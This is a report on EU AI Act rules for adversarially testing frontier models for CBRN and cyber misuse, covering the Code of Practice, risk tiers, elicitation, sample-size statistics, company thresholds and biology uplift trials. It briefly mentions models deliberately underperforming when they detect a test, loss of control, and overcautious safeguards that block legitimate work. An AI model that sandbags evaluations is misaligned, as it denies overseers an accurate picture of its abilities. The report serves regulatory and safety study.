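# Adversarial testing of frontier AI models for CBRN, cyber and critical-infrastructure misuse under the EU AI Act

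## What the AI Act requires and the terms it uses

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its articles deal with AI systems built for a particular purpose, such as sorting job applications, with stricter rules for riskier purposes. During the negotiations, the Council and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, according to the Parliament's briefing on the law's timetable, *AI Act* (2025). People can use these large models, which are behind products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for almost any task, including harmful ones.

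Companies that provide the most capable of these models must test them adversarially, which means trying to make a model do harm or show a dangerous ability in order to find and reduce the risk. Much of this testing concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber-attacks, and attacks on critical infrastructure such as electricity grids and water supplies. In each area, testers check whether a model gives a malicious person knowledge or skill that they could not easily get elsewhere.

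The Act contains little on how to run such tests. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025 by the European Commission, the EU's executive. Its Safety and Security chapter ("the Code") applies only to the most advanced models. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises providers, which are companies that develop a model, or have one developed, and place it on the EU market.

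### Models with systemic risk

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model trained only to predict the shapes of proteins would fall outside this definition, even if a biologist could misuse it. A research prototype that its developer has not yet placed on the market would also fall outside it. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the lower limit for a general-purpose model at 10^23 training operations. Every provider of a model above that limit has duties on documentation and copyright. The testing duties apply only to a smaller group of models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk.

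Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it judges to be equivalent.

Capability is hard to measure, and the most advanced models change every few months, so lawmakers added a numerical threshold. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic calculation, such as a multiplication. A supercomputer performing a billion billion of these every second would take almost four months to reach the threshold.

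Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it. The provider may try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk even though it meets the threshold. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

Some people who broadly support the law have criticised the threshold. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would come under these rules. In a statement published with the Code, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years, many of them no longer near the frontier. They asked the Commission to update the figure, create a quick way to contest the presumption, or consider thresholds based on capability. The computation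 used to train a model is a rough guide to its general ability but does not show how well it understands, say, virology. Crossing the threshold is therefore a reason to test a model, and the tests have to measure those specific abilities.

### The four duties of Article 55

Providers of models with systemic risk have four duties under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, in addition to those of every general-purpose provider. They must:

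- (a) evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" in order to identify and mitigate systemic risks;
- (b) assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, whether these come from the development of the model, its placing on the market or its use;
- (c) keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay;
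- (d) ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Under the AI Act, adversarial testing is one part of a wider duty to evaluate, so even an excellent red-teaming exercise would not be enough on its own. The provider must also document the tests, which gives the AI Office a record to examine afterwards.

The Act refers to "standardised protocols", but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, the European Parliament notes. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Providers that follow the Code must instead run evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". The Code's glossary defines best practice as what providers generally accept as the best way to assess and mitigate a risk, and the state of the art as the forefront of research,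 which goes beyond best practice. A company that only copies its competitors' tests may therefore fall short. The Code allows a simpler method where that is enough to rule out the risk conclusively.

Point (d) concerns protecting the model itself against theft and tampering. The risk that somebody could use the model to help attack a hospital's network, for example, falls under points (a) and (b).

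### Where CBRN, cyber and infrastructure come in

Article 55 does not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyber-attacks carried out with a model's help, or the misuse of models against critical infrastructure. The only infrastructure it mentions is the provider's own, meaning the machines and buildings that house the model.

The Act instead relies on its definition of systemic risk. This is a risk that is specific to models' high-impact capabilities and has a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the businesses and people who build on a model or use it. Most readers would count a biological attack prepared with a model's help as such a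 risk, but this is an interpretation, because the definition does not name such attacks.

Recital 110 of the AI Act lists risks that international work on AI had already identified, including lower barriers to CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and the capacity of models to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, in which lawmakers explain their reasons. They create no duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

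Appendix 1.4 of the Code turns part of this list into four firm categories, called "specified systemic risks": CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Loss of control covers people losing the ability to direct or shut down a model. Harmful manipulation covers the use of models to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers.

A CBRN risk is a risk from enabling CBRN attacks or accidents, and a cyber offence risk is a risk from enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks. Both definitions include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the impact that such actors can achieve. Testers therefore need to consider both beginners who could not have attempted an attack before and experts who could now do more damage. A test designed around one group can miss the help a model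 gives to the other.

Critical infrastructure has no category of its own. It is an example in the definition of cyber offence, which covers attacks "on critical systems (e.g. critical infrastructure)". Appendix 1.1 also lists risks to critical sectors or infrastructure among many examples, alongside risks of major accidents and risks to privacy, the environment and democratic processes.

Signatories must always identify and analyse all four specified risks. They must also define risk tiers for each one, which are measurable levels of capability or risk set in advance and tied to required safeguards. For the examples in Appendix 1.1, a signatory lists possible risks, considers their nature and sources, and decides for itself which are systemic. It need not further analyse any risk it decides is not systemic. For the systemic risks it identifies this way, it may use other criteria where tiers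 are unsuitable.

A scenario in which a model could help hackers disrupt a power grid falls under cyber offence, so the provider must address it. Helping somebody plan physical sabotage of the grid fits none of the four specified risks unless CBRN materials are involved, so the treatment of that scenario depends on the provider's judgement. The same is true if an operator has connected a model to the grid and the model makes a serious mistake, at least where the mistake does not amount to a loss of control.

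The Code does not guarantee separate testing for risks to critical infrastructure, but it sets the shortest reporting deadline for incidents that affect it. Signatories have two days to report an incident in which their model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, compared with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

### The legal standing of the Code

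Every provider of a model with systemic risk must meet the duties in Article 55. The Code is a voluntary tool that providers can use to show that they have met those duties.

Commentators have disagreed about how much protection signing the Code gives. CSET wrote in July 2025 that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that adheres to it complies with the Act. Lawyers at DLA Piper wrote the same month, on the firm's blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025), that it gives no such presumption.

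The lawyers are right, because Article 55(2) treats codes and standards differently. Until a harmonised standard is published, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance. A separate sentence grants a presumption of conformity only for harmonised standards, and only to the extent that a standard covers the duties in question. EU lawmakers confirmed this in a recital to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act. Under that recital, codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

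CSET was still right that companies have a good reason to sign. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the official page on the Code, promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, but they get no guarantee. The AI Office can still examine whether a signatory has kept its commitments, and signing does not in itself show that a company's tests are good.

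A provider that does not sign the Code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The provider can design its own tests, but it has to justify the design. The Act does not list what would count as adequate. CSET suggests that the Code indicates the depth and rigour the Commission is likely to expect from non-signatories too. This seems a fair reading, since the Commission has no other detailed text to compare their methods with.

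### Who has signed

As of 9 September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies and organisations that had signed the whole Code of Practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has made the same commitments on adversarial testing as the others. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

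Fewer companies have to run these tests than the length of the list suggests. Any provider of general-purpose models can sign, and several signatories are small firms. The safety chapter is relevant to a signatory only if it provides a model with systemic risk.

Meta is the most prominent developer that has not signed the code. Its Chief Global Affairs Officer, Joel Kaplan, announced the refusal in July 2025, complaining of legal uncertainties for developers and of "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, Euronews, 2025). Meta did sign a separate EU code a year later, which has caused some confusion, but that code covers the labelling of AI-generated content, not systemic risk (PPC Land, *Meta faces 3 turnover fines in 5 days*, 2026). The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the September list either.

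A company does not break the law by not signing. If Meta or any other non-signatory places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it has the same four duties as OpenAI or Google and must find its own way to demonstrate compliance.

### The vocabulary of testing

Neither Article 55 nor the Code's glossary defines adversarial testing. The Code's examples of evaluation methods include question-and-answer sets, benchmarks, "red-teaming and other methods of adversarial testing", and human uplift studies. People in the field use these terms loosely.

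Suppose that a provider fears its new model could help an untrained person do dangerous work in a biology laboratory.

A **capability evaluation** measures what the model can do. Testers give difficult questions from the field to a helpful-only version, which has few or no safeguards, and compare its score with that of human specialists. They first try to bring out the model's full ability, for instance by giving it tools or more computing time. This step is called elicitation. Without it, a low score may reflect a poor set-up more than a weak model.

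**Safeguards testing** measures what a user could obtain from a model despite its safeguards, which are measures meant to stop misuse, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and restricted access. Testers use the version that customers will get to find out how often harmful requests succeed and how much effort that takes.

In **red-teaming**, people or programs act as attackers and adapt as they go. Red-teaming is a method, so it overlaps with the other kinds of test. Red-teamers who attack the customer version test its safeguards, and those who explore the helpful-only version may find abilities that a fixed set of questions would miss.

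An **uplift study** measures how much access to a model changes people's success rate at a task. Researchers recruit untrained volunteers, divide them at random into two groups and give both the same harmless stand-in task. One group can use only the internet, and the other can also use the model. If 20 of 100 people succeed in the first group and 35 of 100 in the second, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

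These tests can give different results. A model might match specialists on written questions but give little uplift to beginners who do not know what to ask or cannot carry out the practical work. Another might have worrying abilities but effective safeguards. Confusing the tests can also give false reassurance. If testers put capability questions to the customer version, it may refuse to answer, and the final score may not distinguish refusal from ignorance. The Code therefore requires evaluation teams to have enough engineering support to spot refusals that make a model seem less capable than it is.

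All four tests are model evaluations, and the duty in point (a) of Article 55 covers model evaluation as a whole. Which of them also count as "adversarial testing" under that article is debatable, but it matters little for this duty.

### Dates, and what the 2026 amendments changed

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
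| 2 August 2025 | The duties of Article 55 begin to apply |
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties |
| 2 August 2027 | End of the grace period for models on the market before August 2025 |

Nobody could enforce providers' duties during the first year. The AI Office also promised that, during that time, it would not treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they had not carried out all of them immediately after signing, as DLA Piper lawyers reported. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, lists the powers that the Commission has had since August 2026, which include demanding documents, running its own evaluations and requesting corrective measures. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The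 EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The grace period for older models has some months left, but it has limited effect because the leading providers have replaced most of the models it covers.

The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change the testing duties. They changed Articles 50 and 56 but nothing in between, so Articles 51 to 55 remain as adopted in 2024, including the threshold of 10^25 operations. Reports that the EU has postponed the AI Act refer to the requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, which the amendments moved to December 2027 and August 2028.

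Two smaller changes do affect this field. First, lawmakers have removed the Commission's power under the old Article 56 to approve a code of practice by an implementing act, a binding legal measure. Many observers in 2025 expected the Commission to use that power. Instead, the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, monitors how well it achieves its aims, and publishes its view of the code's adequacy. The Code is therefore likely to remain a voluntary document that the Commission has found adequate. Second, a new paragraph in Article 64 requires that the AI Office receive adequate resources for enforcement, subject to the EU's budget procedure. In July 2025, the Code's chairs had asked for 100 staff for the Office's AI safety unit and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole.

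## Turning a feared attack into a test

"Cyber risk" is too broad to test for, so testers need to know who the attacker is, what the attacker is trying to do and where a model would help. Measures 2.1 to 4.2 of the European Commission's Code set out the steps from a named risk to a decision about release. These steps can be applied, for example, to the fear that criminals could use a new model to shut down hospitals.

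### From a risk to a scenario

Identifying the risk takes little effort here, because cyber offence is one of the four specified systemic risks.

The provider then writes risk scenarios. The Code leaves their number and level of detail to the provider, requiring only that they be "appropriate". In a usable scenario, five criminals with experience of online fraud but no specialist hacking skills might pay for an ordinary account with the model. They use it to break into the networks of several hospitals, disable the patient records and demand money. This specifies the attackers' skill, their access to the model, the target and the harm. If the attackers were a foreign intelligence service, the provider would need a different test to measure how much the model adds to the work of experts.

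The next step is risk modelling, which specifies the pathways by which the harm could come about. The team divides the attack into broad stages and asks how far such a group gets today and what the model would add. Much of the evidence is independent of the model, and the Code suggests drawing it from incident databases, expert interviews, literature reviews and market analyses of what other models can do. If this work shows that fraudsters already know how to extort money but usually fail to get into a well-maintained network, the tests should concentrate on the break-in, because a model that writes better ransom notes would change little.

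The provider must also estimate the probability and severity of the harm. It may express the result as a score such as "moderate", a matrix or a range of figures. If 20 such groups try each year, 5% succeed and each success causes €20 million of damage, the expected damage is 20 × 0.05 × €20 million, or €20 million a year. If the model doubles the success rate and draws in 30 more groups, the figure rises to 50 × 0.10 × €20 million, or €100 million. Tests of the model can inform the estimated success rate. The number of groups, which contributes more to the increase in this example, is a forecast of criminal behaviour, so even excellent test results leave much of a risk estimate to judgement.

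METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published a sample safety framework that anyone may copy. It is based mainly on the Code and goes through identification, analysis and acceptance in the same order.

### Risk tiers and the safety margin

The provider judges the results by comparing them with its risk tiers. A tier has to be measurable, so "dangerous hacking ability" would be too vague. A tier for the hospital scenario could be that a group without specialists, using the model, gets into a typical hospital network in at least half of its attempts within a week.

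At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. The provider must also outline the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier reached so far. These requirements are meant to make providers prepare for the next level of risk.

The provider must apply its tiers with a safety margin, which has to allow for the model improving after the assessment, tests underestimating it and attackers getting around safeguards. The Code gives no figure for the margin. In the hospital example, a provider might introduce the safeguards when the measured success rate reaches 30%, well before the 50% that defines the tier.

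Anthropic's recent decisions show two other ways to build in a margin. In its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report published with the model, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether the model passed its first chemical and biological threshold. The company treated the model as if it had and applied the matching protections. For Claude Opus 5.5, it built the margin into the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the company temporarily set its cyber safeguards more cautiously while it worked to block fewer harmless requests. With that kind of margin, the model turns away more of its users' legitimate work.

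A margin is harder to judge when the tests are too easy, because once a model passes most of a test, the score no longer shows how far the model is from the next tier. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's ability, and could not establish one. Those tasks concerned software and AI research, not misuse, but the same problem arises in any field.

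### The thresholds of three companies

Leading developers were using capability thresholds before the Code existed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that every policy METR examined in August 2024 had them, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published such policies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares several of these policies with Measure 4.1, including version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025). The table uses those two versions and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July.

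| Company | CBRN thresholds | Cyber thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon. CB-2: can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop novel ones | None in this policy; a separate compliance framework covers cyber offence |
| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Critical: enables experts to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole process without people | High: removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
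| Google DeepMind | Uplift level 1: helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Uplift level 1: helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

OpenAI's two levels, High and Critical, come closest to the Code's tiers. They describe increasing capabilities, and each has its own safeguards, which apply before release at High and as early as development at Critical. The Code's category includes biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological threats, but the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for the first two and lists the other two only as a subject for research.

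Google DeepMind's CBRN threshold covers all four by name. It combines capability with an estimate of harm, which the Code allows. However, the company sets only one level for each risk. If a model reached that level, the company would have to define another, because the Code requires a tier that no model has reached. The company also sets "alert thresholds" on its tests as a safety margin, meant to give warning before a model reaches the level itself.

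Anthropic sets out its thresholds in two documents. The better-known Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, and its table of thresholds has no row for cyber, nuclear or radiological risks. For legal purposes, the company uses its Frontier Compliance Framework, under which it says it assesses models in tiers for cyber offence and all four CBRN risks. CB-1 and CB-2 apply under both documents.

The novice and expert thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI correspond to the two parts of the Code's definition of CBRN risk, lower barriers to entry and greater impact. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and for CB-2, Anthropic suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. These fixed baselines matter because if testers compared each new model with last year's, every step could look small even as the total help to an attacker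 became large.

Cyber thresholds are difficult for any company to write. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of leading developers, acknowledges that setting and evaluating them "can be challenging". A phrase such as "removes bottlenecks" has to be turned into tasks and pass marks before anyone can test for it.

### Matching the attacker

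Appendix 3.2 of the Code sets a minimum for elicitation. Testers must be at least as good at getting results from the model as the misuse actors in the scenario. They must also test the model in the way people are expected to use it, including with the tools it will have.

The five fraudsters could buy computing time, connect the model to freely available software and try again after a failure. A test that allowed the model one short attempt without tools would not represent what they could do. If the provider planned to sell the model as an agent that works on a computer for hours, the testers would have to run it that way too. An intelligence service could do much more, such as retrain a stolen copy of the model, so testers would need to do more elicitation for a scenario with that kind of attacker.

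Published results show how much each of these choices can matter. The clearest demonstration for tools is *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), which gave GPT-4 Turbo an interface for searching files, editing code and running it. The model fixed 12.5% of the real software faults in a standard benchmark, compared with 1.3% when it received relevant files and had to answer in one go.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, varied the computing budget in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026). Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker with enough money could do the same without any special skill.

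In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a model try software problems up to 250 times each. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% within 250 attempts. Repeated attempts help attackers in the same way if they can tell which one worked.

Refusals lowered Mythos 5.1's scores in red-teaming, uplift trials and the automated tests for CB-1, so Anthropic took several of those scores from an earlier helpful-only version. Even that version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks. The Code also requires testers to guard against models that deliberately do worse when they detect a test.

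Even thorough elicitation can become outdated, because someone may build a better set of tools a month after release. A provider has to update its Model Report, in which it gives the AI Office its risk assessment, if extra tools or computing power materially change what the model can do.

### What a failed attempt proves

Model evaluations must have "high scientific and technical rigour", which the Code divides into three qualities.

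**Internal validity** means that the result is accurate within the test itself. If a practice server crashed during the hospital test, the model's failure to break in would not be evidence of what it can do. The Code's examples of good practice include using large enough samples, keeping test questions out of the training data and inspecting what the model did. Human ratings also need checking, because one opinion can change the result when there are few raters. When three chemistry experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped them, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it zero.

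**External validity** means the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. A practice network with no security staff watching it is easier to attack than a real hospital's network, but one with no forgotten old computers may be harder. The Code suggests documenting such differences and varying the test environment.

**Reproducibility** means that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results, so that others can check them. A provider can demonstrate it by having third parties repeat the test or by giving the AI Office the test's code and data securely. Even small changes to a test can spoil comparisons between models. When Anthropic updated a virology test so that newer models could reason for longer, it had to assess whether the new version was equivalent to the old one.

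Sample size deserves particular attention, because people easily misread a run of failures. Suppose that the model attempts the hospital break-in 10 times and fails every time. If its true chance of success per run is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of 10 failures is (1 − *p*)^10. To find the highest *p* that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, set the expression equal to 0.05:

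(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

Ten failures out of ten therefore still allow a true success rate of up to about 26%. To lower that limit to 5%, testers would need 59 failures in a row, and for 1% they would need 299. Long cyber tests can be expensive, and a provider that cannot afford that many has to rely on other evidence or a wider safety margin.

The second calculation is the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once over repeated attempts. If the true success rate is only 5% per run and the group tries 20 times, the chance that all 20 attempts fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%. At a rate of 26%, which ten failed runs could not exclude, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is more than 99%.

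Both calculations assume that runs are independent. If ten runs share the same faulty tool, they provide closer to one run's worth of evidence, and the upper limit is higher than 26%. The assumption may also overstate the attacker's chance of success over repeated attempts, because a failed attempt on a real hospital can alert its staff, who then block the next one. A provider should therefore report the number of runs, how they differed, and how many attempts the attacker in its scenario could realistically make.

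### Deciding on release, and who sets the limit

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must take measures such as withholding the model, restricting access, withdrawing it or adding safeguards. It then identifies and analyses the risks again and decides whether they are now acceptable. A provider could still release a model that reached a tier, such as the hospital tier in the example, if it added and tested safeguards that made the remaining risk acceptable.

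Companies sometimes hold models back. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development.

One objection is that providers set the limits themselves. The Code sets no maximum probability of a catastrophe and no minimum score that counts as dangerous. A company that accepts more risk could follow every step and release a model that a stricter company would withhold. Anthropic concedes part of this objection in its policy, noting that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment and recommending that third parties decide whether a developer's case for safety is adequate.

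CSET answers that providers must define their tiers in advance, so they cannot adjust their tolerance when a release depends on it. A signatory must finalise its framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. It must also justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, which gives the AI Office reasoning it can dispute.

This reply is only partly convincing. Providers can revise their frameworks, as long as they record how and why. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A revision may well be an improvement, but it shows that thresholds can change. Defining a tier in advance also achieves little if the definition is vague. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that its November model, Claude Mythos 5.2, fell short of CB-2, but complained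 that nobody outside the company could tell what score would have reached it. Anthropic's policy states that the company cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle the question. That admission is candid but hard to reconcile with the Code's demand for measurable tiers.

The Code is stricter than Anthropic's voluntary policy in another respect. Since February 2026, the company has not promised to keep its models' risks acceptable regardless of what competitors do, arguing that pausing alone could leave the least careful developers in the lead. Measure 4.2 makes no exception for competition, so a signatory may not release a model with unacceptable risks even if a rival has already done so.

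### When lighter tests are enough

Fully testing every minor version of a model would waste effort, so the Code relaxes some requirements for a "similarly safe or safer" model. For example, a provider that wants to release a smaller, cheaper version of a model it has already assessed can use the old model as the "safe reference model" and compare the two on each systemic risk separately.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have been through the full assessment, with a Model Report sent to the AI Office. The provider must know enough about how it works and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

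- the provider foresees no materially different risk scenario;
- it scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially add to the risk;
- no other known difference, such as weaker safeguards, would materially increase the risk.

If a model qualifies for a given risk, its provider does not need to use independent external evaluators for that risk or give outside researchers free access to the model for that risk after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider also no longer has to update its Model Report every six months. The provider must still assess the model before release but need not repeat earlier work that remains valid. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or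 complete the work it skipped.

The exemption is narrow, and a model can be exempt for one risk but need full testing for another. Anthropic, for example, judged Claude Opus 5.5 to be below CB-2 partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its weaknesses, which is similar to the Code's comparison. But Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 in every cyber evaluation Anthropic reported, so it could be exempt for that risk only if the gains were minor and added no material risk.

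The wording about minor gains could allow small increases in capability to add up to a large one if each version becomes the reference for the next. Comparing every version with the same early reference model would prevent this, but the Code does not require it.

During development, signatories must also run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, for example after a certain amount of training. These tests are meant to show when a closer look is needed, and they need not meet the standards of Appendix 3. Anthropic similarly omits expensive work such as uplift trials for some models that do not advance the frontier, because it considers the results unlikely to change its assessment. That is reasonable if the lighter tests are sensitive enough to reveal an unexpected jump in ability, which they cannot do if a model already scores near the maximum on them.

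## Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse

The Code treats CBRN misuse as one risk, but most of the published evidence is about biology. For biology, companies and research groups have released question sets, computer-based tasks, expert ratings and trials with volunteers, including one in a working laboratory. For chemistry, there are some expert ratings and a small trial. The most important nuclear testing was done in secret.

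### Written questions

The simplest test of a model's biological knowledge is a set of hard questions with known answers. One of the best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity group SecureBio built with the Center for AI Safety. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, which cover laboratory methods and diagnosing failed experiments but exclude explicitly hazardous material.

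In the usual format, each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model must pick all the correct ones and no others. Random guessing would succeed once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten. Virologists averaged about 22% when they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use the internet but not AI. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94% of experts on questions from their own specialties, according to an article published by METR (2026) on lessons from the laboratory trial described below.

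The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer model, acknowledges that the test measures knowledge relevant to risk and does not show whether a model could help somebody carry out an attack from start to finish. A question about a failed experiment also gives the model an expert's precise description of the problem, whereas a beginner might not notice that anything had gone wrong.

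Scores from different versions are not comparable. Of the 279 questions, 172 include images, and Beam's developers used only the remaining 107.

### Computer-based tasks for agents

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as web search and code. Agent tasks are closer to a real project than single questions are, because an early mistake can spoil all the later steps. Anthropic uses two long virology tasks, developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, in which the model must design a complex process from beginning to end. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 out of 1 notable.

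Such designs are hard to score because nobody carries them out to see whether they work. Anthropic plans to retire another of its automated design tests for this reason. The scoring may wrongly fail some approaches that could work and pass some designs that would not, so the company increasingly doubts that a high-scoring design would work.

Two other tests avoid this problem by using real measurements. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied unpublished data on biological sequences, so the model cannot have memorised the answers. In one test, the model uses sequences with known scores to predict the scores of others and to design new ones that should score higher. Since 2018, Dyno has given the same exercise to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology.

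The comparison with people is inexact because participants were told to spend no more than two to three hours, while each model got two hours of tool use and a budget of a million tokens. A larger token budget might have produced better results, as it did in AISI's cyber tests. Anthropic describes these tests as early indicators, since designing a sequence on a computer is only one part of a weapons programme.

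### Questioning by specialists

A fixed test cannot cover everything a determined attacker might ask. Anthropic therefore has specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence question a model, usually a helpful-only version, at length. They develop a harmful scenario with its help, then rate the uplift it provided and the feasibility of the plan. Uplift runs from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches, to 4, for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Feasibility runs from 0 to 3, where 3 means a motivated expert could carry out the plan without significant changes.

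The biology specialists gave Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, a median uplift score of 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. No specialist has yet given one of Anthropic's models a 4.

Open-ended sessions reveal weaknesses that a score on a question set would not show. Mythos 5.1 tended to present optimistic plans and revise them only when a user objected. It also gave estimates that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them into their plans.

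Specialists' ratings are a poor guide to how much the model would help a beginner, because specialists supply part of the expertise themselves by asking good questions and discarding bad answers. They also rate scenarios they helped to write, so a skilled rater may make the model look better.

### Trials with novices at a computer

An uplift study avoids some of these problems because it has a comparison group. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic ran one to measure how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Partly because of the result, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the danger threshold then in force, and it released the model with stricter safeguards.

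Early trials of this kind were very small, some with eight to ten participants. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger trial, run by SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one longer task, either with several leading models or with the internet alone.

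Overall, access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's abstract describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so with a starting accuracy of 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 corresponds to an accuracy of about 18%. Accuracy therefore rose to about three and a half times its original level, which is still a large effect.

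The results varied widely between tests:

| Test | Novices with internet only | Novices with models | Experts with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| A coding task in biological design | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long-form virology design | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

Novices with models did better than experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available. This does not mean the novices had become experts, because the experts were working quickly and without AI, and the novices could copy answers they did not understand.

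The last row is an exception, as the models gave no advantage in that task. All participants received the published paper it was based on, so those without a model did not have to search for it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this explains the result, but that is uncertain because the organisers also left out part of the instructions by mistake and some models refused to help.

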